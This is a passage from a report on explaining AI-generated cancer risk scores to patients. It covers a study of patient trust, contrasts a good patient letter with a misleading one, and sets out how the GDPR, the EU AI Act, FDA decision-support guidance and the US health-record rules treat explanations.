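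People who tried the finished explanation found it easier to interpret and more useful than the raw rules. However, when the researchers altered the inputs and reran the model, the explanation proved less faithful to the model than a count of how often each input appeared in the rules. The participants were AI experts and people such as health professionals, clinical researchers and caregivers, so women facing the decision might react differently.

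The relevance scores could confuse a patient too. The last step converts each raw score x to 1/(1 + e^−x), and x is never negative. Any factor that appears in even one rule therefore scores above 0.5, although the scale seems to start at 0. The scores also have no plus or minus sign, so a chart of them doesn't show whether a woman's weight raised or lowered her risk.

A label such as "high risk" would be worse. The researchers analysed explanations for 3,670 women, and the rules put 1,044 of these women in the positive class. Only 259 women in the whole dataset developed the swelling, so at least three-quarters of the 1,044 did not. A woman told only that the computer had classed her as positive might refuse a treatment she needed.

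### Telling a patient that the doctor used AI

Patients may react to the use of AI as well as to their predicted risk. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Depending on the group, the doctor used no AI, used AI that highlighted features in an image, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

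People's trust in the decision averaged 5.00 on a seven-point scale when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features. They were also more inclined to feel that the decision neglected their individual circumstances when the AI suggested a diagnosis (3.24 against 2.93). Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the two conditions.

A second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Suggested diagnoses lowered trust if the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not if the doctor assessed the images alone first. A cancer score is more like a suggested diagnosis than like highlighting, so a doctor who reads the record before opening the score has a good reason to tell the patient so.

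Neither experiment varied the reasons patients heard. Rago and colleagues compared explanations, but for fictitious patients. None of these studies gave patients true or false reasons for their own scores.

### A good letter and a bad one

A short letter to the invented patient could read:

> Of 100 people like you, about 9 will be diagnosed with lung cancer in the next five years, and about 91 won't. This is an estimate, and the real number could be between 6 and 14. Among people your age who don't smoke, don't have COPD and have a normal platelet count, the number is fewer than 1 in 100. The estimate comes from a computer model that uses your age (70), smoking, COPD and raised platelet count. Smoking raised the estimate most, followed by the platelet count. Please tell us if any of these details is wrong. We offer a scan to everyone whose risk is above 5 in 100, so we would like to book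 one for you and repeat your blood test. Stopping smoking lowers the risk over time, and we can help you stop.

A bad letter can be shorter and more confident:

> Our AI has found that you are 37 times more likely than normal to get lung cancer, mainly because of your COPD and many years of smoking. If you stop smoking, your risk will fall to 2%.

"Normal" here means the healthy 60-year-old. The patient's risk is 18 times that of a 70-year-old with none of the other risk factors, and about 4 times that of a 70-year-old smoker with no COPD and normal platelets. The letter doesn't give the patient's actual risk or the period it covers.

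The reasons in the letter are also wrong. COPD added least to the score, and the model has no input for years of smoking. The letter leaves out the platelet count, so the patient has no reason to expect another blood test, and it doesn't mention the scan. Its last sentence presents a counterfactual as a promise, but the UK Biobank results suggest a risk of about 7% for someone who has just quit.

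### What the law asks for

Whether the bad letter would also break the law depends on where the clinic is and how it uses the score. The main EU and US rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Does it cover a score the doctor may ignore? | Would a false explanation comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation using the data owes the patient an explanation on request | Only if the score largely settles the decision | No |
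| AI Act Article 13 | The developer owes the hospital clear instructions | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Not if it is in the instructions |
| AI Act Article 86 | The hospital owes the patient an explanation on request | Yes, but only for certain uses | Probably not |
| FDA guidance | The developer gives the doctor the basis of a recommendation, to avoid regulation as a device | Yes | It shouldn't, but no test is required |
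| US health-record rule, until 28 December 2026 | The software developer owes users facts about the model | Yes | The rule doesn't cover reasons for individual scores |

### The GDPR and the phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent ECL, 2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

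According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The bad letter wouldn't comply, however convincing it was, because it describes a calculation based on COPD and years of smoking, which isn't the one the model "actually applied".

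Lawyers differ on what detail the ruling requires. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) says it requires detailed information on the data and formulas. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says it requires an explanation of the procedure and principles rather than disclosure of the algorithm. The second reading fits the judgment better, because the Court held that a complex formula alone isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

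The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A counterfactual or single removal does this, for example "without the smoking entry, your score would be 2.0%". A SHAP chart doesn't, even when it is faithful. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A supplier therefore can't use secrecy to prevent every check of its explanation.

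It is less clear whether the right covers a score that a doctor can ignore. Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the invented clinic's software invited everyone with a predicted risk above 5% for a scan and no doctor looked at the rest, a patient who was refused a scan would have a strong case that the right applies. If a doctor reads each record and can overrule the score, the usual reading is that it doesn't.

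However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, decided in 2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score draws strongly on it. Lawyers disagree about how far this extends beyond credit, and neither case concerned a medical score. In the QCancer experiments, GPs gave the algorithm and their own judgement equal weight on average, which could support an argument that they draw strongly on the score or that they do not.

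The people with the strongest claim to an explanation may also be the least likely to ask for one. If the invented patient's record wrongly listed her as a non-smoker, her score would be 2.0%. She wouldn't be offered a scan and might never learn that the clinic had calculated a score.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as is usual for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A very simple model may fall outside the Act, because lawyers disagree about whether a plain logistic regression is an AI system.

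Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems clear enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The instructions must be complete and correct, and must cover accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, any features that help to explain the output. Instructions that misdescribed how the model reaches its scores would breach this duty, which applies even if a doctor can ignore every score. But the developer owes the duty to the hospital, and Article 13 doesn't clearly require the developer to prove that each patient's explanation is faithful.

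Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The article doesn't explicitly require explanations to be accurate, but one that named the wrong main elements would be hard to defend.

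However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices as such aren't on that list. The list includes emergency triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A public screening programme's use of a risk score to decide who could have a scan might fall under the second of these, but a hospital doctor's use of the same score to help choose a test probably wouldn't. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about cases between these two.

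The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 should therefore apply to most cancer scores from August 2028. The start date for Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification. The cautious assumption is that patients can't rely on it before December 2027.

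### Independent review under the FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. By law, software that supports health professionals' decisions isn't a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

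The exemption is therefore meant for advice that a doctor may ignore. One of the FDA's examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, is similar to a five-year cancer score. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it meets the other criteria. The same would probably apply to the invented model, but Oncoformer would remain a device because it analyses chest X-rays.

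For independent review, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the model was built, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in validation. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. A platelet count that the developer filled in would need a flag. An opaque or proprietary model can qualify if the doctor gets enough of this information.

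In another example, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses its purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. The software is still a device despite these disclosures, because doctors can't tell which inputs it considered, whether the validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

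A false list of key variables should fail too, because a doctor who reviewed it would be reviewing the wrong basis. But the FDA doesn't ask developers to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It says some developers may need usability testing, which shows whether doctors can understand and use an explanation, and "Mainly due to COPD" would do well in such a test even if it were false.

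The mammogram example also matters for the release rule, under which the clinic sends only the score if the leading reason fails. A supplier that often left out the reasons could lose the exemption and have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which seems fair if its model's explanations keep failing.

The FDA's guidance is non-binding and gives patients no right to an explanation. But how an explanation reaches the patient can affect whether the software counts as a medical device. A program that drafts a letter for a doctor to review may be exempt, while one that sends its own recommendations to the patient is a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

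Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its guidance in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, doesn't see a fundamental deregulatory shift. Lawyers in the National Law Review point out that software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device, and that "time-critical" could describe much of healthcare. A five-year cancer score is less likely to be considered time-critical than most medical software.

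### US health-record software

The other federal rule concerns health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool as part of this software have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes, these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known limits. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

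ONC is ending both requirements. Most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office report *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still apply in early December. ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance was costly, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor the tools, not clinicians at the bedside.

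The outgoing rule covers scores that doctors are free to ignore, but it gives patients no information. The 31 facts it requires describe the model as a whole, so a developer could supply them all correctly while the software gave false reasons for every patient's score.

Nonalgorithmic is slightly too pessimistic in arguing that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's review. A developer that wants to stay outside that review still has to let doctors examine the basis of its tool's recommendations, and much of the information the FDA recommends was also on the model card. But hospitals will no longer be able to count on getting the full list. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. None of the 31 is a test of whether the explanations match the model, so a hospital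 that wants such a test has to add it to the contract.
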